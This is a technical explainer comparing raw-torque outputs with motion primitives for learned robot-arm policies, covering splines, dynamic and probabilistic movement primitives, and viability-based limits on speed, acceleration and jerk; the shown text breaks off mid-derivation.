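# Motion primitives instead of raw torques as the outputs of learned robot policies, and what this does for safety

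## From a policy's output to a moving joint

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. In many recent robots, a neural network trained on recorded examples or by trial and error decides how the motors move. Roboticists call this network a policy. It maps what the robot senses, typically camera images and joint angles, to its next action, which is a short list of numbers. Before training, the designer decides what those numbers represent. The set of outputs a policy may give, with their physical meaning, is its action space.

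The numbers a policy outputs can be torques, the turning forces at the joints, and go straight to the motors. They can also describe a short movement, which a separate controller carries out within limits on speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and torque. Both designs can run on the same machine. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the documentation of a research arm, lists torque commands beside position and velocity commands for the joints or the hand, all at 1,000 commands per second. The designs differ in how many stages of control lie between the network and the motors, and therefore in how close a bad output can get to the motors before something else corrects it.

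### One command, followed down the chain

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies that make a seven-joint Franka arm pick up a small red block. The policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera on the wrist, along with the joint angles and velocities, the height of the hand, the state of the grasp and its own previous action. It returns eight numbers between −1 and 1, seven for the joints and one for the gripper.

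In one version of the experiment, the software multiplies each of the policy's seven outputs, one per joint, by 0.06 and adds the result to that joint's present angle in radians (a radian is about 57 degrees). An output of 0.5 so sets a target angle, called the reference, less than two degrees away. A feedback controller compares the reference with the measured angle and computes a torque, the arm's electronics convert the torque into a motor current, and the joint turns. The sensors report the new state, and the policy outputs its next action 40 milliseconds after the first.

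That is 25 decisions a second, an ordinary rate for a policy. Most policies run at 10 to 60 hertz (cycles per second), while the controller underneath runs at about 1,000. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reports 50 hertz for the policy and 500 for the control interface. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic hand that turns two balls in its palm, using a planner at 10 hertz above a position controller at 1,000. Some systems are faster, such as Figure's humanoid system Helix 02, which produces joint targets at 200 hertz according to a separate work, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026). The controller that tracks those targets at 1,000 hertz is itself a learned network rather than a formula written by an engineer.

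The policy and the controller run at different speeds because they do different jobs. A large network needs time to process an image, but a joint under load has to be corrected before the network finishes. Without the controller, the policy has to make these fast corrections too. Gao and colleagues point out that torque control leaves more of the work of stabilising the arm to the policy, which then has to meet the deadlines of the control loop.

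### Five quantities at one joint

The position of a rotating joint is its angle, $q$. Velocity, $\dot q$, is the rate at which the angle changes, acceleration, $\ddot q$, is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk, $\dddot q$, is the rate at which acceleration changes. If two lifts reach the same acceleration, the one that reaches it more abruptly has the higher jerk. These quantities describe motion, whereas torque, $\tau$, is a cause of it. Torque is measured in newton metres (N m), and one newton metre is the turning effect of a force of one newton at the end of a lever one metre long.

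Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the limits for the company's Research 3 arm. The first joint can turn 2.9 radians either way, at up to 2.62 rad/s, with acceleration up to 10 rad/s² and jerk up to 5,000 rad/s³. The torque limit is 87 N m at each of the four joints nearest the base and 12 N m at the other three. At these limits, the first joint needs about a quarter of a second to reach full speed, but only two milliseconds to go from zero to full acceleration. The arm aborts the motion if a joint command exceeds the limits on position, velocity, acceleration or jerk.

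### What a torque does

The rigid-body equation connects torque to motion. Lynch and Park (2024), in *Dynamics of Open Chains*, a textbook chapter, write it with a single term for everything that is not inertia. With that term split up, and contact added, it reads

$$\tau = M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + g(q) + J(q)^{\top} f .$$

The first term is inertia times acceleration. The inertia $M$ depends on the arm's posture, since a stretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The second term covers friction and the forces that one moving link exerts on its neighbours, which depend on velocity. The third, $g$, is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. In the last term, $f$ is the force with which the arm presses on whatever it touches, and the matrix $J^{\top}$ converts that force into torques at the joints. Simulators use the same equation to compute acceleration from torque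 at every time step.

A joint's movement is hard to predict from torque alone, because the same torque has different effects in different positions. For example, if a joint carries a 3 kg load at the end of a weightless link half a metre long, about 15 N m holds the load still when the link is horizontal. When the link hangs straight down, gravity exerts no turning force on the joint, so the same 15 N m accelerates the load at 20 rad/s², twice the limit Franka sets for its arm. If a policy held that torque for one 40-millisecond cycle, the joint would gain 0.8 rad/s, or about 45 degrees per second, before the next decision.

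### The feedback law

The usual remedy is a controller that measures and corrects many times per policy decision. Its most common form is the proportional-derivative law,

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\mathrm{ref}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q .$$

The first term acts like a spring, pulling the joint toward its reference in proportion to the remaining distance. The second acts like a damper, opposing the joint's velocity to keep it from overshooting. The engineer chooses the gains $K_p$, which sets the spring's stiffness, and $K_d$, which sets the damper's strength.

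With a stiffness of 100 N m per radian, the horizontal link in the example would sag by about eight degrees, because the spring needs that much error to produce 15 N m. Engineers therefore often add a term that supplies the torque for the expected load in advance. Gao and colleagues include such a term in their version of the law, for gravity, friction or contact. The remaining difference between the commanded and actual motion is the tracking error, which matters a great deal in fast work. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) lists minimal tracking error in the low-level position controller among the requirements for a robot that is both fast and precise under a learned policy.

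The law also multiplies the position error by the stiffness even when the reference is unreasonable. If the reference jumps by one radian, a stiffness of 100 N m/rad immediately produces a torque command of 100 N m, more than the strongest joint of the Franka arm can deliver. A feedback controller under the policy therefore does not guarantee smooth or moderate motion. Some part of the system must also keep the references close together and well timed.

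An engineer cannot swap one controller for another after training and expect the same behaviour. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) makes this point about policies that output joint positions. Such a policy trains with the controller in the loop, so it learns the combined effect of its commands and the controller's response.

### How training produces a policy

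Imitation learning is one of two common kinds of training. People demonstrate a task, for instance by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations. *HWAM* (2026), which presents a model for humanoid robots, notes that demonstrations mainly provide poses and motion paths. A recording of poses contains no torques to copy, so this data is better suited to training a policy that outputs motions. The HWAM policy accordingly generates reference trajectories, which a tracking controller executes.

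Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot, often a simulated one at first, acts, and a reward function that the designer has written scores the result. Azimi and colleagues, for example, reward a hand that gets closer to the block and a block that gets closer to its target height. The aim, as Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) write it in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards,

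$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the sum runs over the steps of one attempt.

The algorithm has to try actions before it can rank them, which is called exploration. In the experiments of Azimi and colleagues, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the software draws the action at random from the bell curve they define. Before training, the network's internal weights are random numbers, so the mean carries no information about the task and the first actions are effectively noise. Training then moves the mean toward the actions that received more reward.

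Such noise can damage a physical robot. Suppose a torque policy runs at 1,000 hertz and adds fresh noise to every command, with a standard deviation of 5 N m. Franka Robotics limits changes in torque to 1,000 N m per second, which is 1 N m between consecutive commands. Roughly nine out of ten changes would exceed that limit. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) reports that noise that changes at every step normally makes real robots move jerkily, which can lead to poor exploration or even damage. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) names the gearbox and the actuators as the parts at risk.

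How much this matters depends on where the policy is trained. In simulation, the noise can't break a real gearbox, and it can be turned off after training. In *Fade to... Red?* (2026), a study of smoother kinds of exploration noise, the deployed policy uses only the mean action. But the mean action is not necessarily smooth. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019) warns that torque policies can learn to output rapidly oscillating signals, so engineers usually have to encourage smoothness before running them on hardware.

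### Two designs and two claims

In the first design, the policy sets a raw torque for every joint at every step, with no feedback controller between the policy and the motors. In the second, it selects a motion primitive, a short movement of fixed form specified by a few parameters, such as an end position and a duration. A trajectory generator turns this choice into a timed path of joint positions, and a low-level controller tracks the path. Much current practice falls between the two designs. The block-lifting policy above sends a controller a new target every 40 milliseconds, but there is no planned path, and nothing ensures that successive targets form a movement the arm can perform.

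Raw torque outputs are trivial to implement, as *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* observes, and they let the policy make the robot behave in any way that physics permits. *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) adds that the feedback gains largely predetermine how a position-based policy behaves, whereas a torque policy doesn't have this bias and suits a wider range of robots and tasks. A designer who restricts the policy to a set of movements gives up some of these advantages and needs a reason to do so.

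Each design makes it easy to bound the quantity it commands, so the broad claim that movements are easier to bound than torques is doubtful. Software can cap torque at 87 N m with a single comparison, but the resulting motion is hard to bound because it depends on posture, speed, load and contact. With a planned path, software can calculate velocity, acceleration and jerk by differentiation before the motor turns, but it needs the rigid-body equation to predict the torque, and the contact force depends on objects that the path doesn't describe. Similarly, the specification of the Franka arm requires joint commands to satisfy limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, but lists only one necessary condition for torque commands, a limit on how fast the torque changes. The narrower claim worth testing is that motion is more useful to bound than torque, and that a system can bound it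 for every choice the policy may make, provided the arm stays close to its path.

The other reason is that movements are easier to inspect. A torque policy for seven joints at 1,000 hertz outputs 7,000 numbers a second, and none of them can be interpreted without knowing the arm's state at that instant. A half-second movement may need eight numbers (an end angle for each joint and a duration), and a program can check the whole path for collisions before the arm moves. A person could also check a drawing of the path, but not in the 40 milliseconds that some policies leave between decisions.

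## What counts as a motion primitive

Roboticists use the term "motion primitive", or "movement primitive", for many kinds of output. In *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026) draw on over 700 papers and name five reasons to use primitives: they are simple, reusable and adaptable, robots can learn them from demonstrations, and the resulting motion can look human. These are mostly reasons of convenience, and a robot arm with human-like motion can still hit someone.

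The three features in the earlier definition matter more for a safety argument: a primitive has a fixed form, it has far fewer parameters than motor commands, and something other than the policy executes it. The form is fixed if the rule that turns the parameters into a complete, timed path is written before the policy runs.

Because a motion primitive has a fixed form, an engineer can compute its path before the arm moves, and can sometimes prove a property of every path the primitive can produce. Having few parameters limits the movements the policy can command. The primitive also runs separately from the policy, which can't change the path partway, so the arm attempts the same path that a program has just checked.

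A torque policy that commands a seven-joint arm every millisecond outputs 7,000 values for a one-second reach. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2021) fits a one-second reach along a single coordinate with ten basis functions, which are overlapping bell-shaped curves with one adjustable weight each. At ten per joint, the whole arm needs 70 weights. A blend of ten smooth curves can't change sign every millisecond, as the torques can. But having fewer values doesn't limit the size of each weight, and a smooth movement can still be much too fast.

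### From torque to named skill

The usual options differ in how much the designer settles before the policy makes any choice.

| Output | What the policy chooses | What the designer settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw torque | A turning force per joint at every control step | Nothing about the motion |
| Joint target | An angle per joint | The feedback law that pulls the joint there |
| Waypoint with velocity | An angle and a speed per joint for a set moment | Also the curve that leads to the waypoint |
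| Spline | A few control points, sometimes the timing | The type of curve and how its pieces join |
| Dynamic movement primitive | A goal and a duration, sometimes weights | Equations that draw the joint to the goal |
| Probabilistic movement primitive | A point to pass through, or weights | The basis functions and the spread of the demonstrated movements |
| Named skill | A skill and its arguments, such as grasp(x, y, z, angle) | The whole routine, including the approach and the closing of the gripper |

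Raw torque has none of the three features. A joint target comes close, with one number per joint and a controller to act on it, but it lacks a rule for where the joint should be at each moment on the way. The outputs in the remaining rows can qualify as motion primitives, depending on the lower-level system that carries them out.

Lower down the table the order is only rough. Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that splines, probabilistic primitives and several of their relatives share one formula,

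$$q(s) = \Phi(s)\,w ,$$

where $s$ is the phase, which measures progress through the movement, $\Phi$ contains the basis functions and $w$ the weights. The types differ in the choice of $\Phi$ and in what they assume about $w$. A spline with three control points leaves a policy less freedom than a dynamic movement primitive with fifty weights.

Named skills change the kind of decision the policy makes. *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, mentions two well-known examples: SayCan, which selects skills partly by how feasible each one is, and Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program that combines robot actions. The research systems RAPS and MAPLE train a policy to pick both the skill and its arguments. With grasp(x, y, z, angle), the policy no longer decides how high the hand passes over the table or how hard the gripper closes, so a mistake in either is the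 engineer's. But the name alone guarantees little, because "grasp" may run either a planned trajectory or another neural network that sends joint targets until it succeeds. Nobody can compute the network's path in advance.

### Splines

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces. A few control points set its shape, though the curve need not pass through them. *ABPolicy* (2026) trains a network to predict control points instead of a list of actions. In *B-spline Policy* (2026), the network also outputs the knots, which set where one piece ends and the next begins. Because the curve is continuous, the controller can sample it at whatever rate it needs, even though the policy runs far more slowly.

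Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spline Policy*, mainly use quadratic pieces. For one joint, a piece with control points $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ is

$$q(r) = (1-r)^2\,p_1 + 2r(1-r)\,p_2 + r^2\,p_3 ,\qquad 0 \le r \le 1 .$$

The three coefficients are never negative and always add up to one, so every point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points. If the control points lie within the joint's range, the whole curve does too. This test is conservative, since the curve can stay in range even when $p_2$ is slightly outside it.

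The velocity of a piece lasting $\Delta$ seconds is likewise a weighted average, of $2(p_2-p_1)/\Delta$ and $2(p_3-p_2)/\Delta$. The first joint of the Franka arm has a limit of 2.62 rad/s, so for a quarter-second piece, keeping neighbouring control points within 0.33 radians of each other is enough. A program can check this with two subtractions, and the check covers the whole piece, including the instants between the controller's samples.

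Limits on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, are harder to meet with quadratic pieces, because acceleration is constant along each piece and may jump where two pieces meet. Franka's limit of 5,000 rad/s³ allows acceleration to change by at most 5 rad/s² per millisecond. Smoother joins need higher-order polynomials. Kicki and colleagues use B-splines, a standard family of piecewise polynomial curves. A designer can set a B-spline's velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at both ends by fixing the first and last few weights.

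A network that outputs splines can still output poorly spaced control points. Tian and colleagues compared three policies on handwriting-like motions, with 25 disturbances for each of three shapes. The baseline was a diffusion policy, which generates a block of actions by removing noise from random numbers in stages. Its maximum speed under disturbance was 13.0 m/s. The same kind of policy with spline outputs reached 14.3 m/s. A third version used the spline to define a velocity at every nearby position, directed back toward the curve and along it, and its maximum speed was 0.25 m/s. The spline format alone therefore did not reduce speed under disturbance. The reduction came from how the system executed the curve, and 0.25 m/s is a measured maximum, not a guaranteed limit.

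### Dynamic movement primitives

A dynamic movement primitive generates its path by simulating a spring. In the formulation of Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, with symbols adapted to avoid a clash with torque and gravity, the equations for one joint are

$$T\dot z = \alpha\big(\beta\,(q_{\mathrm{goal}} - q) - z\big) + f(s),\qquad T\dot q = z,\qquad T\dot s = -\gamma s .$$

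Here $T$ sets the time scale, $z$ is the velocity multiplied by $T$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Without $f$, the equations describe a damped spring that pulls $q$ to the goal, and with $\beta = \alpha/4$ it arrives without overshooting. The phase $s$ starts at 1 and decays toward 0, taking the place of a clock. The forcing term $f$ gives the movement its learned shape:

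$$f(s) = s\,(q_{\mathrm{goal}} - q_0)\,\frac{\sum_i \psi_i(s)\,w_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(s)} ,$$

where $q_0$ is the starting angle and each bell-shaped function $\psi_i$ is large during one part of the movement only. The weight $w_i$ therefore determines how hard $f$ pushes, and in which direction, during that part. Each joint has its own goal and weights, while a shared phase keeps the joints in step. One demonstration is enough to find the weights. Software inserts the recorded motion into the first equation, solves for the $f$ that would have produced it, and fits the weights by linear regression.

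The spring resembles the feedback law from the previous section, but it exists only in software and outputs a desired position, velocity and acceleration, which a separate controller turns into motor commands.

The path reaches the goal whatever the weights. The fraction in $f$ is a weighted average of the $w_i$, so it can't be larger in size than the largest weight, $W$. Hence

$$|f(s)| \le s\,W\,|q_{\mathrm{goal}} - q_0| .$$

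Since $s$ decays exponentially, this upper bound falls to zero for any finite $W$. Ijspeert and colleagues then combine the goal and the forcing term into a single moving target, $u = q_{\mathrm{goal}} + f/(\alpha\beta)$. The spring follows $u$, which settles at the goal. Even with random weights from an untrained network, the path would end at the goal, provided the goal doesn't move.

But the proof covers only where the path ends. Suppose all weights are zero, $T$ is one second, $\alpha$ is 25 and the goal is one radian away. The spring alone starts with an acceleration of 156 rad/s² and reaches 4.6 rad/s. The limits for a Franka arm's first joint are 10 rad/s² and 2.62 rad/s. Well-chosen weights lower both peaks. Saveriano and colleagues train their example on a minimum-jerk reach, the smoothest movement between two points in a given time. For one radian in one second, this reach peaks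 at 1.9 rad/s and 5.8 rad/s², within both limits. If the policy halves the duration and keeps the same weights, the peaks rise to 3.75 rad/s and 23 rad/s², which exceed both limits. Ijspeert and colleagues present this kind of rescaling as an advantage, and stretch one movement from about 0.15 to 1.7 seconds with the same weights.

The route is not fixed either. In one of their examples, the joint reverses direction before it arrives. This would be harmless in free space but might not be next to a wall. They also warn that when a movement starts and ends at the same angle, one variant of the forcing term divides by a very small constant, so moving the goal by 0.01 can enlarge the learned movement a hundredfold. Scaling by the movement's overall amplitude avoids this problem.

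It makes more sense to compute the path and check it than to cap the weights, which would be a crude safeguard. Saveriano and colleagues note that the exponential phase is already very small after 0.6 seconds of a one-second movement, so the learning algorithm needs large weights to reproduce the final part. A large weight may have little effect there, but the same weight at the start would cause violent motion.

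If a motion follows an acceptable path too fast, software can slow it down. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SPECTRA* with a primitive built from sine and cosine waves. They find the steepest slope and sharpest curvature of each joint's path with respect to phase, then use these to calculate the highest constant phase speed that keeps every joint within its velocity and acceleration limits. The arm follows the same path more slowly. They measure jerk but don't limit it, and they state that the method guarantees nothing about torque, contact force or collisions.

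### Probabilistic movement primitives

People never repeat a movement exactly, and the variation contains information. If ten demonstrations of a pouring motion differ at the start and agree at the cup, accuracy probably matters at the cup. Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, therefore replace the single set of weights with a distribution. At time $t$, the position of one joint is

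$$q_t = \phi_t^{\top} w + \varepsilon ,\qquad w \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma) ,$$

where $\phi_t$ contains the values of the basis functions, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average position is then $\phi_t^{\top}\mu$ and its variance is $\phi_t^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi_t + \sigma^2$. With the weights of all joints in one vector, the covariance also records how the joints move together, so fixing the angle of one joint yields the most probable angles for the others. The price is that learning needs several demonstrations.

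To make the arm pass through a new point $q^*$ at time $t$, software conditions the distribution on that point. The new mean of the weights is

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\,\phi_t\,\frac{q^* - \phi_t^{\top}\mu}{\sigma_*^2 + \phi_t^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi_t} ,$$

where $\sigma_*$ is the precision with which the arm should hit the point. Paraschos and colleagues stress that the adapted movement stays within the original distribution, unlike the adaptations of a dynamic movement primitive.

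That is reassuring for targets near the demonstrations, but the formula doesn't reject distant ones. Suppose the demonstrated end angles average 1.0 radian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy asks for 2.0 radians to within 0.01. The calculation returns a mean of 1.99 radians with a standard deviation of about 0.01, even though this is about ten of the original standard deviations from the demonstrated mean. Sampling has a similar weakness, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. About one draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, or one every six minutes for an arm that draws a movement each second. The distribution therefore can't serve as a limit, but it does provide a measure of how unusual a request is, which a dynamic movement primitive lacks.

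Paraschos and colleagues derive the feedback controller from the learned distribution of movements and a linear approximation of the arm's dynamics, so that the arm reproduces both the average movement and its spread. The controller is separate from the policy, but its gains come from that learned distribution, so anyone who relies on it as an independent safeguard has to check those gains as well.

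### Outputs that are hard to classify

A waypoint only 32 milliseconds ahead, the kind of output that Sony's table tennis robot Ace uses, can count as a motion primitive. If it specifies an angle and a velocity for each of seven joints, exactly one cubic polynomial per joint connects it with the present state. These fourteen numbers determine the path, and a controller follows it, so the waypoint has all three features. A program can check the speed and acceleration of each segment before it begins. But a segment tells an observer little about what the arm is about to do, because the first joint of the Franka arm turns less than five degrees in 32 milliseconds even at top speed. A segment within the limits is also not necessarily safe. From top speed, the joint needs about 20 degrees to stop at its maximum deceleration, so an acceptable segment can end in a state from which the joint can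 no longer stop in time.

Action chunks are more common. A chunk is a block of consecutive actions that the policy predicts at once. *NAT* (2026) describes the robot executing some or all of these actions before querying the policy again. The diffusion policies that Tian and colleagues used for comparison output 16 actions at a time, which would be 112 numbers for seven joints. A chunk has a fixed length, but its shape is unconstrained, so neighbouring entries can be any distance apart. The entries can be joint targets, which a controller carries out, or torques, in which case the chunk is only a longer list of raw commands.

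A chunk therefore has at most separate execution. The software has the whole chunk before the first action runs, so it can test every target for joint range and collisions. The motion between targets still depends on the controller, and velocity can change suddenly where chunks join, as Tian and colleagues found when a chunked policy replanned repeatedly while pushing a T-shaped block. Fitting a spline to each chunk turns it into a motion primitive, and the velocity bound from the control points then applies to the fitted curve.

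A learned latent code is a short list of numbers that a second neural network, the decoder, expands into actions. UniVLA, one of the models in the survey *Physical AI*, shares such codes across robots with different bodies. A latent code resembles a motion primitive in that it is small and a frozen decoder is a fixed rule of sorts. But a spline's formula yields a bound for all control points in a given range, while a decoder with millions of parameters usually comes with no such bound. Two nearly identical codes may produce very different motions, so testing a thousand codes does not show what the next one will do. A safety claim can still be defended for individual movements, because software can decode each code and check the resulting path before releasing it.

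Many vision-language-action models, which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction, output tokens from a finite vocabulary, like the word fragments of a language model. A program called a detokenizer converts the tokens back into a chunk. In the FAST scheme, according to *NAT*, the tokens stand for rounded coefficients of a cosine transform, so the detokenizer applies a known formula. In other schemes, the detokenizer is a learned decoder. One wrong token may shift the hand by a millimetre or send it across the table. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) found that policies routinely compose token sequences that never occur in the encoded demonstrations, and that the standard training objectives do not control how severe the resulting action errors are.

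Most detokenizers need the complete token sequence before they can produce any action, so a program can check the whole chunk before the arm moves. *NAT* describes streaming tokenizers, which let the robot start on the first actions while the policy is still generating the rest. This saves time but makes that check impossible.

Spline-based tokens are the strongest candidates for motion primitives. BEAST, which *SplineWAM* (2026) describes as spline tokenization with a fixed duration for each block, is an example. If the tokens stand for control points and the vocabulary covers only angles within the joint's range, every token sequence gives a path within that range, even if no demonstration contains that sequence. The same argument also bounds speed, but the bound is too high to be useful. Neighbouring control points could lie at opposite ends of the 5.8-radian range of Franka's first joint,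 and a quarter-second quadratic piece between them would reach 46 rad/s, almost eighteen times the joint's speed limit.

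## Keeping every choice within speed, acceleration and jerk limits

A useful bound holds for every output the policy can give and is close to what the robot can actually do. A vocabulary of spline tokens that allows 46 rad/s meets only the first condition. Some systems meet both by calculating, before each decision, which motions are still safe given how the joint is moving now, and letting the policy choose only among those.

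### A torque cap is not a speed limit

A joint can exceed its speed limit while its torque stays within a cap. Suppose a policy commands torque directly at a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg m², and software caps the torque at 87 N m, the limit for the four strongest joints of a Franka arm. Ignoring gravity and friction, the joint can accelerate at up to 87/0.5 = 174 rad/s². Franka Emika's *Robot and interface specifications* lists a speed limit of 2.175 rad/s for the same four joints on the company's earlier Panda arm. Starting from rest at the maximum allowed torque, the joint passes that speed after 12.5 milliseconds, when it has turned less than one degree.

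Limiting how fast the torque may change helps a little. At Franka's limit of 1,000 N m per second, the torque has to build up, so the joint passes 2.175 rad/s after 47 milliseconds instead. That is still shorter than the 50 milliseconds between decisions of a policy that runs at 20 hertz.

Under a lower torque cap, the arm would still exceed its speed limit, only later, because speed keeps increasing for as long as an unopposed torque acts. Even the 15 N m from the earlier example with the 3 kg load would push the hanging load past the limit in little more than a tenth of a second. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave the arm too weak to lift the load.

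Engineers use torque limits to set acceleration and jerk limits. *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026), on a robot that learns to juggle, derives its acceleration limits from the motors' peak torque and its jerk limits from how fast the torque can change. The derivation ignores velocity-dependent forces and the effect of one joint on another, and includes a reduction factor of 0.8 to keep the motors from saturating. With such simplifications, an arm that stays within its acceleration limit may still need more torque in some postures than its motors can supply, so torque needs a separate check.

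### Why clipping each step fails

Software can clip each command by predicting the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the next step and reducing any value outside its limits. This prevents every violation at the next step, but it does not prevent later ones.

Consider a joint that turns at 2 rad/s and can brake at 10 rad/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{\dot q^2}{2\,\ddot q_{\max}} = \frac{2^2}{2\cdot 10} = 0.2\ \text{rad}.$$

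Suppose the joint is moving at 2 rad/s, 0.25 radians from the end of its range, and the policy decides every 50 milliseconds. If the policy keeps the speed constant for one step, the joint moves 0.1 radians. It is still inside its range, its speed is permitted and its acceleration is zero, so there is nothing to clip. But it now has 0.15 radians left and needs 0.2 to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it reaches the end of its range at 1 rad/s.

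A limit on jerk makes matters worse, since the joint can't start braking at full strength. If the stop begins and ends with zero acceleration, and the joint is fast enough to reach full deceleration in between, the distance becomes

$$\frac{\dot q^2}{2\,\ddot q_{\max}} + \frac{\dot q\,\ddot q_{\max}}{2\,\dddot q_{\max}} .$$

With a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³, the joint needs 0.3 radians to stop instead of 0.2. If it is speeding up at 10 rad/s² when the stop begins, it needs 0.67 radians, because its speed first climbs to 2.5 rad/s while the acceleration falls to zero. Jerk limits protect the gearbox but make emergency stops longer. At the 5,000 rad/s³ that Franka Robotics permits for its Research 3 arm, the limit adds only 0.002 radians to a stop from constant speed, so the added distance matters mainly when designers choose a much lower limit to get smoother motion.

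Software that wants to prevent such dead ends has to distinguish states that are within the limits now from states that can stay within them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, call the former feasible and the latter viable. A set of viable states that the robot never has to leave is a control invariant set: from each state in it, some permitted command always keeps the robot within its limits. For one joint with a limit on acceleration and none on jerk, the set consists of the positions and speeds that satisfy

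$$-\sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{\max}\,(q-q_{\min})}\ \le\ \dot q\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{\max}\,(q_{\max}-q)} ,$$

together with the ordinary speed limit. A joint in this set can brake to a standstill in time, and every state it passes through on the way also belongs to the set. With a jerk limit, the present acceleration matters too, and the set gains a third dimension.

If software permits only choices that keep the joint in such a set, every permitted choice leaves at least one permitted choice at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. In the example, holding the speed at 2 rad/s breaks no limit but takes the joint out of the set, because the highest permitted speed at 0.15 radians from the end is 1.73 rad/s. The software would have had to slow the joint one step earlier.

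Franka Robotics publishes a speed limit of this kind for the Research 3 arm. For motion of the first joint toward the upper end of its range, it is

$$\dot q_{\max}(q) = \min\Big(2.62,\ \max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2\cdot 6\,(q_{\max}-q)}-0.66\big)\Big)\ \text{rad/s}.$$

The formula leaves a wide margin by using a deceleration of 6 rad/s², although the joint's limit is 10, and subtracting a further 0.66 rad/s from the resulting speed. At 0.25 radians from the end, the joint may turn at 1.07 rad/s, less than half of what the braking distance alone would allow. It may use its full speed only when at least 0.9 radians away.

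*VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm is strong enough to hold itself up in every posture, any viable state remains viable when all joint velocities shrink by the same factor. The proof runs the original safe trajectory in slow motion and shows that the motors can still produce the torques. Slowing all the joints in proportion is therefore a safe correction, but the proof doesn't cover slowing one joint while the others keep their speed.

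All of this is also possible with torque control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compute the range of accelerations that keeps each joint viable, convert it into torque limits with the rigid-body equation, and test the resulting controller on a Franka arm. But any error in the modelled forces then shifts the torque limits. If the policy chooses motions instead, software can calculate the safe range from position, speed and acceleration alone.

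### Turning the safe range into an action space

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, do this for position, speed, acceleration and jerk together. At each decision, the network outputs one number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint. Software calculates the lowest and highest acceleration that the joint can safely have at the next decision, and maps the number linearly onto that range:

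$$\ddot q_{\text{next}} = \ddot q_{\text{low}} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,\big(\ddot q_{\text{high}}-\ddot q_{\text{low}}\big).$$

Between the policy's decisions, the commanded acceleration changes linearly, and a trajectory controller follows the resulting motion. The policy can only choose outputs within the limits, so no filter has to reject outputs that exceed them.

The hard part is finding the two ends of the range. Kiemel and Kröger calculate the highest safe acceleration under each of the four limits and take the smallest. For the lower end, they take the largest of the lowest safe accelerations. The acceleration and jerk limits are easy to handle because they concern only the coming interval. The speed limit requires looking further ahead. *TrueÆdapt* (2020), an earlier version of the method, explains that a joint accelerating hard near the speed limit may be unable to level off in time without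 breaking the jerk limit.

Suppose a joint turns at 1.9 rad/s with zero acceleration, a speed limit of 2 rad/s, a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³ and a decision every 50 milliseconds. The jerk limit alone would permit any next acceleration between −5 and 5 rad/s². At 5 rad/s², however, the joint would pass 2 rad/s before its acceleration could return to zero. At 2 rad/s², it gains 0.05 rad/s while the acceleration rises over one interval and another 0.05 rad/s while it falls over the next, reaching the speed limit with zero acceleration. The safe range is therefore −5 to 2 rad/s². An output of 1 now means accelerating at 2 rad/s², −1 means braking at 5 rad/s², and 0 means braking at 1.5 rad/s². The network has to learn that the effect of an output depends on the joint's state, so its inputs include each joint's position, speed and acceleration.

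In the same example, if the software let the speed peak at 2 rad/s at any moment, the joint could accelerate at up to 2.6 rad/s². The peak would then fall between two decisions, and the joint would already be slowing down by the second one. *TrueÆdapt* notes that this makes the speed oscillate below the limit. Kiemel and Kröger avoid the oscillation by placing the peak on a decision time.

The position limit takes the most work. The highest safe acceleration is the one after which the joint, braking as hard as it may, comes to rest exactly at the end of its range. If it rests after $t_s$ seconds, then

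$$\dot q_0+\int_0^{t_s}\ddot q(t)\,dt=0,\qquad q_0+\dot q_0\,t_s+\int_0^{t_s}\!\!\int_0^{t}\ddot q(u)\,du\,dt=q_{\max}.$$

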